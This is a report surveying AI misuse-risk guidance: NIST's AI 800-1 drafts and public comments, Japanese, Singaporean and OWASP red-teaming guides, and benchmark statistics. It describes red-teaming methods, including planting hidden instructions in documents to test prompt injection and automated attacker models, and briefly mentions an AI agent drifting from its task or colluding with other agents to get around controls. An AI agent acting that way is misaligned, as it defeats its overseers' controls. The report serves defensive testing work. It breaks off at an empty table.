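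The list of suggested documents is especially detailed for this work. It includes the tasks used for each threat profile, the results, a sample of the test data and an explanation of how the tasks relate to the risk. The method should be clear enough for someone else to repeat the test.

The second draft adds an appendix that classifies tests by setting, grading method, whether the model works alone or with a person, and how closely the task resembles the misuse. This resemblance largely determines what a developer can conclude from the result.

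| Relation to the misuse | Example | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | Fairly direct evidence of what an attacker could do |
| Safe substitute | Helping someone make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one | Nearly as much, if the two tasks need the same skills |
| One step of the misuse | Fixing a simple flaw in a piece of malware | Failure suggests that the model could not complete the whole chain |
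| Similar skills | Helping with ordinary laboratory work | Partial evidence, which depends on how similar the skills are |
| Easier task | Spotting security flaws in short pieces of code | Failure suggests low risk, while success shows little |

An obvious first test for the coding company is "capture the flag", a set of security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. A model that cannot solve puzzles that take experts a short time is unlikely to manage real break-ins that take them much longer. A high score is harder to interpret, because the puzzles are smaller and simpler than real systems and their designers made sure that each one has a solution.

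If the model does well, the company can build an isolated copy of a business network to test whether the model can get in, move from machine to machine and avoid common defences. The company needs a range of tasks, because a model that is good at finding memory errors may be poor at finding design faults in a login system. It should use one set of tasks to improve the prompts and tools and another for the final score. Private tasks are more reliable, because many of the puzzles have published solutions that the model may have seen in training or could look up during the test.

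The company also has to decide how many attempts to allow the model. An attacker looking for a vulnerability in a program can have the model try many times and use the one answer that works, while an attacker inside a closely monitored network may get only one chance. The institute recommends matching the test to the scenario and recording the cost. The company must still decide how many tasks are enough, how much to spend and what score should concern it.

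Biological testing is slower and more dangerous. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes four methods: automatic question sets, longer assignments that experts grade, open-ended exploration by experts, and uplift studies. The institute considers laboratory uplift studies the most comprehensive, and recommends letting participants try each task several times because people often improve a great deal after early failures. It also recommends looking closely at the most successful participants, because a model that turns one novice in 50 into a competent virologist could pose a serious risk even if the average improvement looks modest.

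If different tests of biological capability disagree, the institute advises developers to be cautious, especially about wrongly concluding that a model is harmless. One of its examples does not fit this advice. Laboratory studies have found that model A gives enough help with making a virus to be dangerous. Model B scores much lower than A on questions about laboratory problems, so its developer might conclude that the risk from B is manageable. But B could still give enough help to be dangerous. The comparison would be reassuring only if the studies had shown that A gave too little help to matter.

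### Attacking the safeguards

Red-teaming has a narrower purpose in AI 800-1 than in the executive order, whose definition covered almost any search for flaws. The red team tries to get past the safeguards and misuse the model for a goal the developer set beforehand. The coding company might ask its team to try to take over machines in a test network, using the finished product with its filters on, and count how many they succeed with.

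The second draft includes these recommendations:

- Choose people who can do the task, considering their expertise, their independence from the developer, their range of perspectives and any conflicting incentives.
- Set a clear goal and a measure of success, and give the team a reason to succeed.
- Compare the team's skills, money and time with those of a real attacker, and make up for any shortfall by giving the team more access or an easier task.
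- Tell the team at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn.
- Remove legal obstacles, for example by waiving the terms of service.
- Test with different levels of access, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds.
- Consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards and inside a product.

The company would record the risk it was testing for, the goal, the team's members and their expertise, the time, resources and access the team had, and a summary of the results. This covers much of what Feffer and colleagues had found missing from published accounts of red-teaming.

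The recommendation to make up for a shortfall is useful because no company can test for as long as attackers will. If five specialists have four weeks and the attackers have a year, the company could split the break-in into stages and let the team start each stage without having completed the one before. If the team still fails, the result is more convincing. NIST does not specify how much extra help makes up for the missing 11 months.

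The two drafts differ most on independence. In the first, the institute recommended relying on external experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". In the second, independence is only one consideration in choosing a team, so a company could use its own staff and still follow the advice. The first draft also recommended that developers justify a claim that attackers were unlikely to misuse a model by verifying that an adequately resourced red team could not misuse it. The second recommends only finding out whether the team can.

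In 2024 NIST recommended that developers state how long a red team's results should be considered valid, because new ways around safeguards keep becoming public. It dropped this recommendation in 2025 but advised developers to consider such methods when assessing risk.

### Deciding on release, monitoring and disclosure

The fifth objective is to reduce the risk before release. The company chooses safeguards in proportion to the risk, gathers evidence that they work, and estimates the risk that remains. The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety because attackers will learn more after the release. It suggests a larger margin if the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain. The main document to keep is the company's explanation of why it judged that it had managed the risk adequately.

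A programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may send a coding model the same request. In the cyber appendix, the institute acknowledges that a developer may be unable to block all misuse without also blocking legitimate work, and suggests combining filters with user accounts, monitoring and staged release. The text does not specify how long the stages should last. A developer could, for example, give verified security teams access for three months before it opens the model to everyone, but that may not be enough, because many organisations are slow to install repairs and some old systems can no longer receive them.

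If the risk is still too high, the company decides whether to modify or delay the release. The first draft also included cancelling it. In its 2024 advice on development, the institute listed not developing the model as an option when no practical safeguard was sufficient. In 2025, it referred instead to significant changes of plan, including a delay if necessary.

The sixth objective covers misuse after release. The company monitors use of the model while protecting privacy, for instance by scanning automatically and having people review only suspicious cases. It decides in advance who will respond to an incident, and may hold drills. It also sets up channels for reports from staff and the public, and pays rewards for reports. It publishes a policy on flaw disclosure and promises not to sue researchers who follow it in good faith. Outsiders can easily check most of these steps, because a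 company would normally publish its policies and reward terms.

Under the seventh objective, the company publishes regular reports on its tests, safeguards and decisions, at least with each major version of the model. It also shares information on its risk management with other developers and reports incidents of misuse to suitable outside bodies, such as incident databases. It can withhold details that would help an attacker.

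In the first draft, NIST recommended that developers share information with recipients who were independent of them and able to hold them to account, for example by making their shortcomings public. The second draft omits this recommendation. A developer following the second draft could therefore disclose a great deal to business partners and other developers without telling anyone who had a reason to object.

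### What commenters wanted

More than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They disagreed most sharply about open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A researcher at the Mercatus Center (2024) was disappointed to find open-source AI treated as "something of an inconvenient afterthought". The think tank TechFreedom complained that the institute had ignored the benefits of open source. It recommended the test of marginal risk and benefit that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, had used in its report on open models.

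The AI Alliance, a coalition that argued for open models, also asked for a marginal risk approach. It cited NTIA's finding that open models bring more people into AI research, reduce the market power of a few large companies and let users keep their data private. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body for companies developing the most advanced models, also asked the institute to make its guideline consistent with NTIA's report and the AI Risk Management Framework.

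Schuett and colleagues accepted that open models had significant benefits but wanted stricter advice for the most capable ones. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot withdraw it or keep it from particular people. They therefore recommended that developers not openly release a model more capable than all existing ones. The institute did not go that far, but in the second draft it suggested offering a model through an online interface before publishing its parameters, and working with the websites that host open models to deal with versions intended for misuse.

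Other commenters wanted the institute to spread responsibility more widely. SIIA, a software industry association with nearly 400 member companies, argued in the summary of its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that developers could not manage misuse alone, and that practices without technical guidance should be labeled "aspirational". Its staff members Abbate and Lekas added that the draft treated very different models alike. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation requested advice on systems in which several AI models interact, since misuse could spread from one to another.

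The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society objected to the draft's scope in *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They argued that developers could not manage misuse properly while setting bias aside. For example, fake sexual images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people. Automatic filters often remove too many images of LGBTQ+ people from training data, so a tool for detecting fake images could fail the people it should protect.

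The last of the six commenters in the table, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank in California, responded to the second draft. Its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) introduced the idea that an AI agent could become an insider threat if it drifted from its assigned task or worked with other agents to get around controls. IST also proposed an extra practice under the sixth objective, in which developers would study the misuse they had failed to detect and improve their methods.

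| Commenter | Main requests | In the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues (GovAI) | Capability thresholds; a structured argument that each release of a highly capable model is safe; monitoring suited to agents; physical security | Matching of capabilities to safeguards, but no capability thresholds; no structured safety argument, though developers explain why safeguards are adequate; no advice on monitoring agents; physical security added |
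| CDT and Data & Society | Inclusion of bias and discrimination; a wider range of experts; clearer advice on risk tolerance | Bias still out of scope; diversity of perspectives added for red teams; more on weighing costs and benefits |
| SIIA | An "aspirational" label for untested practices; different advice for different models; a role for the whole supply chain | No label, but a note that some objectives may be out of reach for now; more on open models; a new section on the supply chain |
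| Center for Data Innovation | A distinction between predictable risks and those that depend on context; advice on interacting AI systems; incident reporting; advice for open and closed models | No such distinction; nothing substantial on interacting systems; incident reporting kept from the first draft; more on open models |
| AI Alliance | Marginal risk; open and closed models; proportionate advice; the whole ecosystem | All four to a considerable extent |
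| Institute for Security and Technology | Risks from agents; a more detailed life cycle; regular review of misuse detection | Not applicable, since IST was commenting on this draft |

The new section on the supply chain gives roles to eight groups: companies that rent out computing power, websites that host models, businesses that adapt models or build them into products, app stores and similar platforms, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies, and the public. For instance, a hosting site can forbid certain uses in its terms and report evidence of misuse. The coding company's customers could use the section's advice on safeguards they can add themselves.

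The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Several groups had asked for the same changes, so it is impossible to tell from the text who persuaded NIST. But the second draft clearly met requests for flexibility and shared responsibility more fully than requests for firmer standards. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) called for more specific recommendations on reward programmes, threat profiles and risk thresholds. The second draft has more detail on threat profiles and one new recommendation on rewards, but drops the advice to set risk thresholds.

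NIST adopted some recommendations only in part. In its comments on the first draft, IAPS, another policy institute, recommended reorganising the objectives to follow a model's life cycle. NIST kept the seven objectives and added a diagram showing where each fits in the cycle. IST then objected that the diagram's stages overlapped, making it hard to assign a safeguard to a particular stage, and proposed seven stages of its own.

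CDT judged the second draft a marked improvement and accepted that one document could not cover every risk. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, CDT still asked the institute to explicitly recommend independent experts, since employees have an interest in test results. It also wanted the institute to say more about users' privacy during monitoring and to explain the purpose of each suggested document, because companies can produce vague, unhelpful paperwork.

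### An unfinished draft

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days after the second draft came out. NIST kept the consultation open until 15 March 2025. NIST had also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation did not affect.

In March 2026, NIST's web page on the guideline still listed the second draft as the latest version and gave the 2025 deadline for comments. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, listed the guideline in December 2025 as "processing consultation", its status since the deadline. Neither page mentions a final version, a replacement or a withdrawal, and it is unclear whether any of these followed later in 2026. A company that says it follows AI 800-1 should therefore specify which draft it means, especially if it claims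 to use independent red teams or risk thresholds.

The institute has since taken up some of the missing subjects separately. In January 2026, under the name CAISI, it asked for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, with a deadline of 9 March, according to *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) by the standards body ANSI.

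## Step-by-step red-teaming guides from Japan, Singapore and industry, 2024 to 2026

NIST's draft on misuse advised developers on who should be on a red team and what to record, but said much less about how to run an exercise from beginning to end. Agencies in Japan and Singapore, and the security foundation OWASP, have published guides that explain how to run one.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides a red-teaming exercise into 15 steps, from the first proposal to checking that the fixes worked. The institute released the first edition in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025, after trying the method on a system that looks up documents before answering.

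The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, treats red-teaming as one part of testing. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) also covers benchmarks and pass marks, and draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real products.

OWASP (2025) announced its GenAI Red Teaming Guide in January 2025. It covers weaknesses in models and faults in how companies connect them to other software. The project's web page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, now also lists a newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the manual has eight phases, starting with planning and scoping.

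| Guide | Intended readers | What the team tests | How it ranks findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Companies that develop or provide AI systems, especially product managers and executives | The whole system, including the model as far as access allows | By likelihood and damage to the business, with no fixed scale |
| IMDA | Developers, testers and compliance staff | The finished application, then its parts | Against pass marks that the company sets, with no failures allowed for the worst harms |
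| OWASP | Security professionals, engineers, red teams and risk managers | The model and the system around it | By risk |

### Setting the scope

Under the Japanese method, the product's manager or the security department first sends senior management a proposal stating the purpose, schedule and likely cost. The team then collects diagrams of the system, traces how text enters and leaves the model, and lists the plug-ins, their permissions and the existing filters. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the team to find out what other software does with the model's output, where the model gets its information, and whether an outsider could tamper with its training. The first two questions would stand out for the furniture retailer's assistant, because it can issue refunds and reads letters from strangers.

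The team also decides what kind of attacker to imitate, such as one who comes in over the internet, works in the company's office or has access to its data centre. It also agrees how much proof it needs, which can mean pointing out that an attack is possible, gathering evidence that it is likely to work, or carrying it out.

IMDA starts from the harm an application could do. It lists five common risks: false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A company reviews how people will use its product, checks which risks apply, and tests most thoroughly where failure would be serious.

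IMDA's example is a chatbot that summarises medical histories and advises on how urgently patients need care. It might leave out an illness or systematically recommend less care for some groups. IMDA suggests that data leaks may be less of a concern because only staff use the chatbot, although it still recommends a few simple tests. This seems too relaxed for medical records. One of the Japanese institute's examples is an internal system that reveals one member's confidential information to another.

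The Japan AI Safety Institute requires teams to consider seven concerns from its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024): toxic output, misinformation, fairness, dangerous or unintended uses, privacy, security and robustness. The institute updated that guide in July 2026 to cover AI agents, but its red-teaming guide still dates from March 2025, so a team testing an agent gets attack advice that predates the update. IMDA has left methods for testing agents to later editions of its kit.

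### Choosing the team and its access

In the Japanese guide, an attack planner designs and carries out the attacks. This person needs to know both AI and conventional security testing, and must be independent of the manager responsible for the product. Specialists in the product's field help identify what could go wrong. For a medical product, they might be doctors, pharmacists or lawyers. A company without suitable staff can hire outsiders under a contract that protects confidential information, forbids subcontracting and allows audits.

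This is firmer than NIST's second draft, in which independence is only one consideration. But a colleague from another department would qualify despite having an interest in the company's success.

IMDA suggests choosing the team to suit the purpose of the test. Adversarial tests need people with technical skills, a search for a particular harm needs specialists in that harm, and an open-ended search benefits from a mixture. It also suggests including the product's intended users, people who have experienced harassment or discrimination, and junior staff, who may try more creative approaches. Because testers may see distressing material, companies should limit their exposure to it and arrange support.

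A red team's access depends on who made each part of the system. A company that rents a model over the internet can usually test it only from the outside. It may get few logs, and it cannot inspect the training data for personal information. If it uses an open-source model or its own, it can also examine the internal parameters. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore advises teams to plan access to each part separately. It also tells them to follow the supplier's terms of use, which may limit the number of queries. NIST's advice to waive such terms for red teams helps only if the supplier agrees.

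The team must also choose between testing the live product and testing a copy. Tests on the live product are more realistic, but they can slow or interrupt the service for customers. If the product learns from what users type, a test attack could do lasting damage. A copy is safer, but it may behave differently from the live product.

### Planning the attacks

The Japan AI Safety Institute separates risk scenarios, which identify a weak point and the damage that could follow, from attack scenarios, which describe where the attacker starts and what the attacker does next.

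The attack planner first explains the weak points to the rest of the group. Data scientists and security staff judge whether an attack is feasible and how far it could spread through the system. The product's manager and the risk department then estimate how much it would harm the business. The group keeps the scenarios that are most likely to succeed or would do the most damage.

In each attack scenario, the team checks whether harmful material can reach the model, whether the model then produces harmful output, and whether that output gets past the remaining defences. For the internal system, the team would first check whether the database held more confidential information about members than it needed. Someone posing as a member would then try to get the system to reveal it, and the team would see whether the answer reached that person. The results help the company decide which repairs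 to make, such as removing unnecessary records or improving a filter.

Some attacks would be unethical or illegal to carry out even as a test. The institute recommends still describing the high-risk ones in the report. Otherwise, a reader might assume the system had withstood an attack that nobody tried.

Before the attacks begin, the team agrees when to stop, whom to call if something breaks and how to restore the system. It warns the people responsible for connected systems and prepares for a real attack during the exercise. It can also ask them to switch off some alerts, because the tests may trigger many of them. But the institute wants the red team to report whether the system's operators noticed the successful attacks, which it cannot find out if all the alerts are off.

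### Testing by hand and by program

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends starting with a program that runs a large collection of known attacks, whatever the product. Such programs often report that an attack succeeded when it did not, so specialists check the promising results by hand.

The specialists then design attacks for the particular product, working backwards from the damage they want to cause to the input that might cause it. When they test the complete system, they adjust their approach according to how it responds. AI agents can also devise attacks and sometimes find routes that experts miss, but people have to give them a goal and tune their instructions. Because results vary from run to run, the team decides in advance what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attack.

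IMDA uses benchmarks for foreseeable problems and red-teaming for problems that a fixed set of questions would miss, especially in long conversations. It also describes automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks the product, scores the reply and revises its next attempt. The testing company Prism Eval used this method to test Changi Airport's customer-service chatbot for six kinds of harmful behaviour.

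Another company, Advai, combined several methods to test CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages. It began with public benchmarks, including 300 samples from one and 100 from another. People then wrote 386 more prompts that reflected the scams and misinformation the service deals with. IMDA concluded that these custom tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

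Programs can also generate many test questions from a few written by people. Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, wrote 68 questions on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. A testing firm used language models to turn them into 680. This saves a lot of writing, but it can't cover subjects that the original questions left out.

To test how an application handles hidden instructions, IMDA suggests putting them in test documents that the application will read, then giving it ordinary tasks. Testers check whether it obeys the planted text or treats it as information. The retailer could run this test before launch, using harmless documents and imaginary refunds.

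If attempts are independent, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to be 99.99 per cent sure of detecting a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time. IMDA puts the number at roughly 10,000, which would give only about a 63 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

### Judging and ranking the findings

IMDA advises keeping the scoring simple, for example by marking each answer as harmful or harmless, because people apply finer scales inconsistently. A team can count how often the product answers acceptably, how often it refuses, and how many exchanges it takes to get an unsafe answer. Refusals need separate review because a product that refuses harmless questions is safe but not very useful. The testers, outsiders or another language model can mark the answers, but people should check a sample of any marked by a model.

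The company sets its pass mark before testing so it cannot change it to suit the result. It can base the mark on human performance, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version of the same product. For illegal content and severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends "hard-gates", which allow no failures. Even then, a perfect score shows only that the product passed the cases tested.

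Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe answers. A chatbot tested on all of them could give 80 unsafe answers and still reach the mark. Litmus therefore requires an investigation after even one failure on a high-stakes subject. IMDA lets companies raise or lower a pass mark after testing if they have evidence for the change and document it.

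AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how Moonshot, a free testing tool, can turn a score into a grade from A to E instead of using a single pass mark. A manager can read the grade quickly, but would have to look at the failed answers to know whether they were embarrassing or dangerous.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide sets no pass mark or fixed scale for rating flaws. The person who plans the attacks reports what each flaw could do to the system. The product's manager then writes a final report that adds the likelihood of an attack and the damage to the business. Two companies may therefore rank the same flaw differently, often with good reason. For example, a hidden instruction is more serious in an assistant that issues refunds than in one that only recommends furniture.

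The institute says the attack planner must be independent of the product's manager, but this arrangement weakens that independence by giving the manager a large say in how serious the findings appear. Senior management and the security and risk departments discuss the final report, which helps counter the manager's influence if they also see the attack planner's original report.

### Reporting, repairing and testing again

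A red-team report in the Japanese format covers the test conditions, attack routes and scenarios tried. For each successful attack, it includes the input, the system's response and the reason the team counted it as a success. The team also suggests fixes and reports any urgent flaw immediately, before finishing the report. After the attacks, the company closes the testers' temporary accounts and restores any defences it had relaxed.

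The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends making repairs in stages, starting with emergency measures. Because no filter is certain to work, it advises combining several defences and continuing to adjust them.

The company can then confirm a repair by checking the system's settings, reviewing documents or, "if necessary", repeating the red-teaming. Only a repeat test shows directly whether the attack still works. By then the original team may be gone, because under the institute's process it disbands once management approves the improvement plan. Whoever does the retest has to rely on the team's records, which should be detailed enough to reproduce each attack.

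Companies often try to fix a fault by changing the standing instructions they give the model. IMDA advises them to run the full set of tests again after doing so, because a change that fixes one fault can cause another. After release, a small selection of tests is enough for a routine review, but a company should repeat the original tests when it switches to a new model or adds a major feature. User complaints may show that the tests need new questions.

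The Japanese institute wants companies to guard their red-team reports, since an attacker could use them. This is sensible while a flaw remains unfixed, but it also means outsiders may never learn how thorough the exercise was. Feffer and colleagues had already found this problem in published accounts of red-teaming. IMDA's case studies show that companies can explain how they tested a product without publishing a list of working attacks.

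### The Berkeley profile and wider standards

The Japanese and Singaporean guides mainly help companies test products built on language models. The profile by Barrett, Newman and colleagues, published at the University of California, Berkeley, is for developers of the general-purpose models themselves. It follows the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with red-teaming under Measure and decisions about the findings under Manage. This helps developers that can red-team competently but have not decided who will act on the results.

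IMDA similarly links its kit for applications to the Measure function and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests fitting its steps into the frameworks companies already use for project management and software quality.

These links make it easier for a company to add red-teaming to its existing procedures, but they do not make two companies' results comparable, because each can still choose its own attacks, team and acceptable level of failure.

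### Missing security stages and missing people

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams neglect stages that are well established in cybersecurity. Security teams normally imitate a realistic attacker and agree on formal rules for the exercise, whereas AI teams often go straight to questioning the model.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide addresses much of this criticism. It treats AI red-teaming as an extension of conventional red-teaming, and its steps include choosing an attacker, agreeing when to stop and testing the software around the model. The annex gives the most detailed help with planning and carrying out the attacks, because the institute judged that this part needed the most expertise.

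The criticism applies better to IMDA, which uses "red-teaming" to mean probing what an application writes and leaves most conventional security testing to other guidance. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, from another OWASP project, also omits conventional testing because it is already well covered elsewhere. That is a fair reason to keep a document short, but if a company assigns the two kinds of testing to separate teams, both may miss an attack that starts in the model and does its damage in a database.

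*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) examines who takes part in red-teaming and who defines harm. Under the Japanese guide, the company largely decides both. Its staff consider fairness and privacy, but they also rank attacks by their effect on the business, such as lost sales, a falling share price or lawsuits from shareholders. Harm to people who are neither customers nor likely to sue could be ranked low.

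IMDA also tells companies to consider their reputation and legal position, but adds physical and psychological safety, people's opportunities in life and effects on society. It points out that the people affected may not be the users. For example, doctors might use a diagnostic application, but its mistakes would affect their patients.

In late 2024, IMDA ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers of the DEF CON test. Specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and cultural studies, first identified how bias appears in their own countries, then tested models for it in their own languages. They found that biased answers were not uncommon even in everyday use. Gender bias was the most frequent kind, often in situations involving women and caregiving.

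The participants in this exercise both defined the harm and searched for it, which answers part of the criticism well. But most were still experts, and their involvement ended with the findings. Under IMDA's guidelines, each company decides how much bias its product may show and still pass.

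## Guidance on measuring: benchmarks, safeguards and uplift, 2025 to 2026

A company can follow the red-teaming guides from Japan and Singapore and still not know what its results show. If 300 attacks on its model all fail, the model may be well protected, or the testers may have tried 300 versions of one weak attack. In 2025 and 2026, government testing bodies began to publish advice on this problem. In a post on measurement science, CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, wrote that people who evaluate AI systems often fail to state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. It wanted evaluators to attach an estimate of uncertainty to each value, as other sciences do.

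### NIST's practices for benchmarks

On 30 January 2026 CAISI published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). In its guideline on misuse, AI 800-1, CAISI had told developers to measure dangerous capabilities. The new draft covers one common way to measure any capability, in which a program gives a model or an agent a fixed set of tasks and grades the answers. CAISI called the practices preliminary and voluntary in NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is mainly for technical staff at companies that develop, use or independently test AI systems.

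The practices cover, in order, choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, CAISI wants evaluators to first write down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the result, and then record whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or only something related to it.

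The company building a model for programmers, from the discussion of AI 800-1, might start with "cyber capability" as its objective, which is too vague to test. "Finding memory errors in unfamiliar programs without help" is better because the company can then see that multiple-choice questions about computer security would be only a stand-in. The narrower objective also limits what the company can claim afterwards.

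CAISI considers benchmarks most useful when the tasks are structured, change little over time and have answers that a program can check, and less useful when judgement is subjective or a person works alongside the model. It also considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially important, since the model may find the answers online.

Evaluators should report a confidence interval or standard error with each score and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if testers repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the true value. If a model answers 80 per cent of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The interval extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly 74 to 86 per cent, so another model that scores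 84 per cent may be no better.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, reported results this way when they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the models' success rates on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack.

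In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers objected that a single average can hide how dependable a system is, drawing on their study of the reliability of AI agents, which covered 14 models and 500 benchmark runs. Two agents might both succeed 80 per cent of the time, one because it always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100, and the other because it completes every task four times out of five. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but would have to check everything the second one did.

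Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. NIST appears not to have published a final version, and evaluators were still using the January draft in July. In August, NIST proposed a broader method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. The draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out four stages through which an organisation assembles a set of test events and tools suited to its own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the AI Risk Management Framework calls for. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

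### Getting a fair score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives more specific advice to outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The paper builds on AI 800-2 and covers elicitation, or getting a model's best performance, in more depth.

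Evaluators can change a model's score by changing the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, or the settings that control how random its word choices are. The score can also depend on which company runs the model, because some providers compress a model's parameters to save money or limit how much text it can take in. NAAIMES therefore recommends recording the provider, the model version and all the settings, and stating whether the model's safeguards were on. If a score differs greatly from the developer's own, evaluators should investigate before they publish it.

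Evaluators comparing several models should grade all the answers in the same way, but they need not use identical prompts. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, so evaluators who want to find out the most each model can do should adapt the prompt to each.

Evaluators can mislead themselves by reporting the best score from many prompts. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 equally good prompts, and chance moves each score independently with a standard error of 2.8 points. The best score will on average be about six points too high. NAAIMES calls failing to use separate data for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

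Its remedy is to divide the questions into three groups. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80 per cent to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. They should not look at the last group until they have finished making adjustments.

Dividing the questions removes one source of error but leaves fewer questions for the final test. A benchmark of 200 questions would leave about 50, and a score of 80 per cent on 50 questions has a margin of about 11 points on either side, twice the margin for all 200. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in each group usually matters more. With a small benchmark, an evaluator might do better to adjust the prompts on questions from another source.

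Evaluators also have to choose how to combine repeated attempts. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem each time, and it makes nine independent attempts, the result could be any of these:

- 20 per cent, if the evaluator reports the average;
- 87 per cent, if one success in nine is enough;
- 2 per cent, if most of the nine attempts have to succeed.

The second figure is relevant for an attacker who can keep trying, while a hospital that will use the first answer it gets needs the first figure. If an evaluator reports "the score" without naming the method, readers can't tell which figure it is.

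NAAIMES, like IMDA, recommends that people check a sample of the judge's decisions when a second language model judges the answers. Errors in the measured rate can be large when the behaviour is rare. For example, if 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a judge that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones will report about 29 harmful answers, nearly three times the true number.

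### More answers or more questions

Asking a model the same questions repeatedly can make a result look more certain than it is. If an evaluator asks each of 200 questions ten times, the standard formula treats the 2,000 answers as independent and gives a margin of error of less than two points. But a model that can answer a question will usually get it right all ten times, so the evaluator learns much more about how the model does on those 200 questions than about how it would do on others.

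NIST took up this problem in AI 800-3, a statistical report of February 2026. NIST is interested in a model's "generalized accuracy", which is its expected performance on the wider range of questions that the benchmark is supposed to represent. Its method is to fit a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression that can separate the effect of the AI model from the effect of the question. In its simplest form, with *p* as the chance of a correct answer, the equation is

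log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27 per cent chance if the difficulty is 2. An evaluator who estimates how much difficulty varies between questions can work out how far the score might have moved with a different set of questions.

NIST tested the method on 22 of the most capable language models and three widely used benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Its estimates of question difficulty are also useful. For instance, if the strongest models fail a question that weak ones pass, the official answer may be wrong.

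The statistics cannot correct for a badly chosen benchmark. If the coding company's questions all concern one programming language, the result will only estimate how well the model answers questions about that language, and the company's staff will still have to guess how well it handles others.

### What no failures in 300 tries shows

Safeguard tests often end without a single successful attack. The ordinary formula for the standard error then gives zero, which wrongly implies that the testers are certain of the attack success rate.

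It is better to ask how high the true success rate could be without making 300 failures in a row surprising. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking natural logarithms gives 300 × log(1 − *p*) = log(0.05), which is close to −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound after *n* tries without a success is about 3 ÷ *n*.

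Even a 1 per cent success rate matters, because an attacker can try more than once. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, and a more than 99 per cent chance in 500. So a company could run 300 tests without a failure and still release a model that a persistent attacker would probably defeat in an afternoon.

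| Tries without a success | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 new tries, if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
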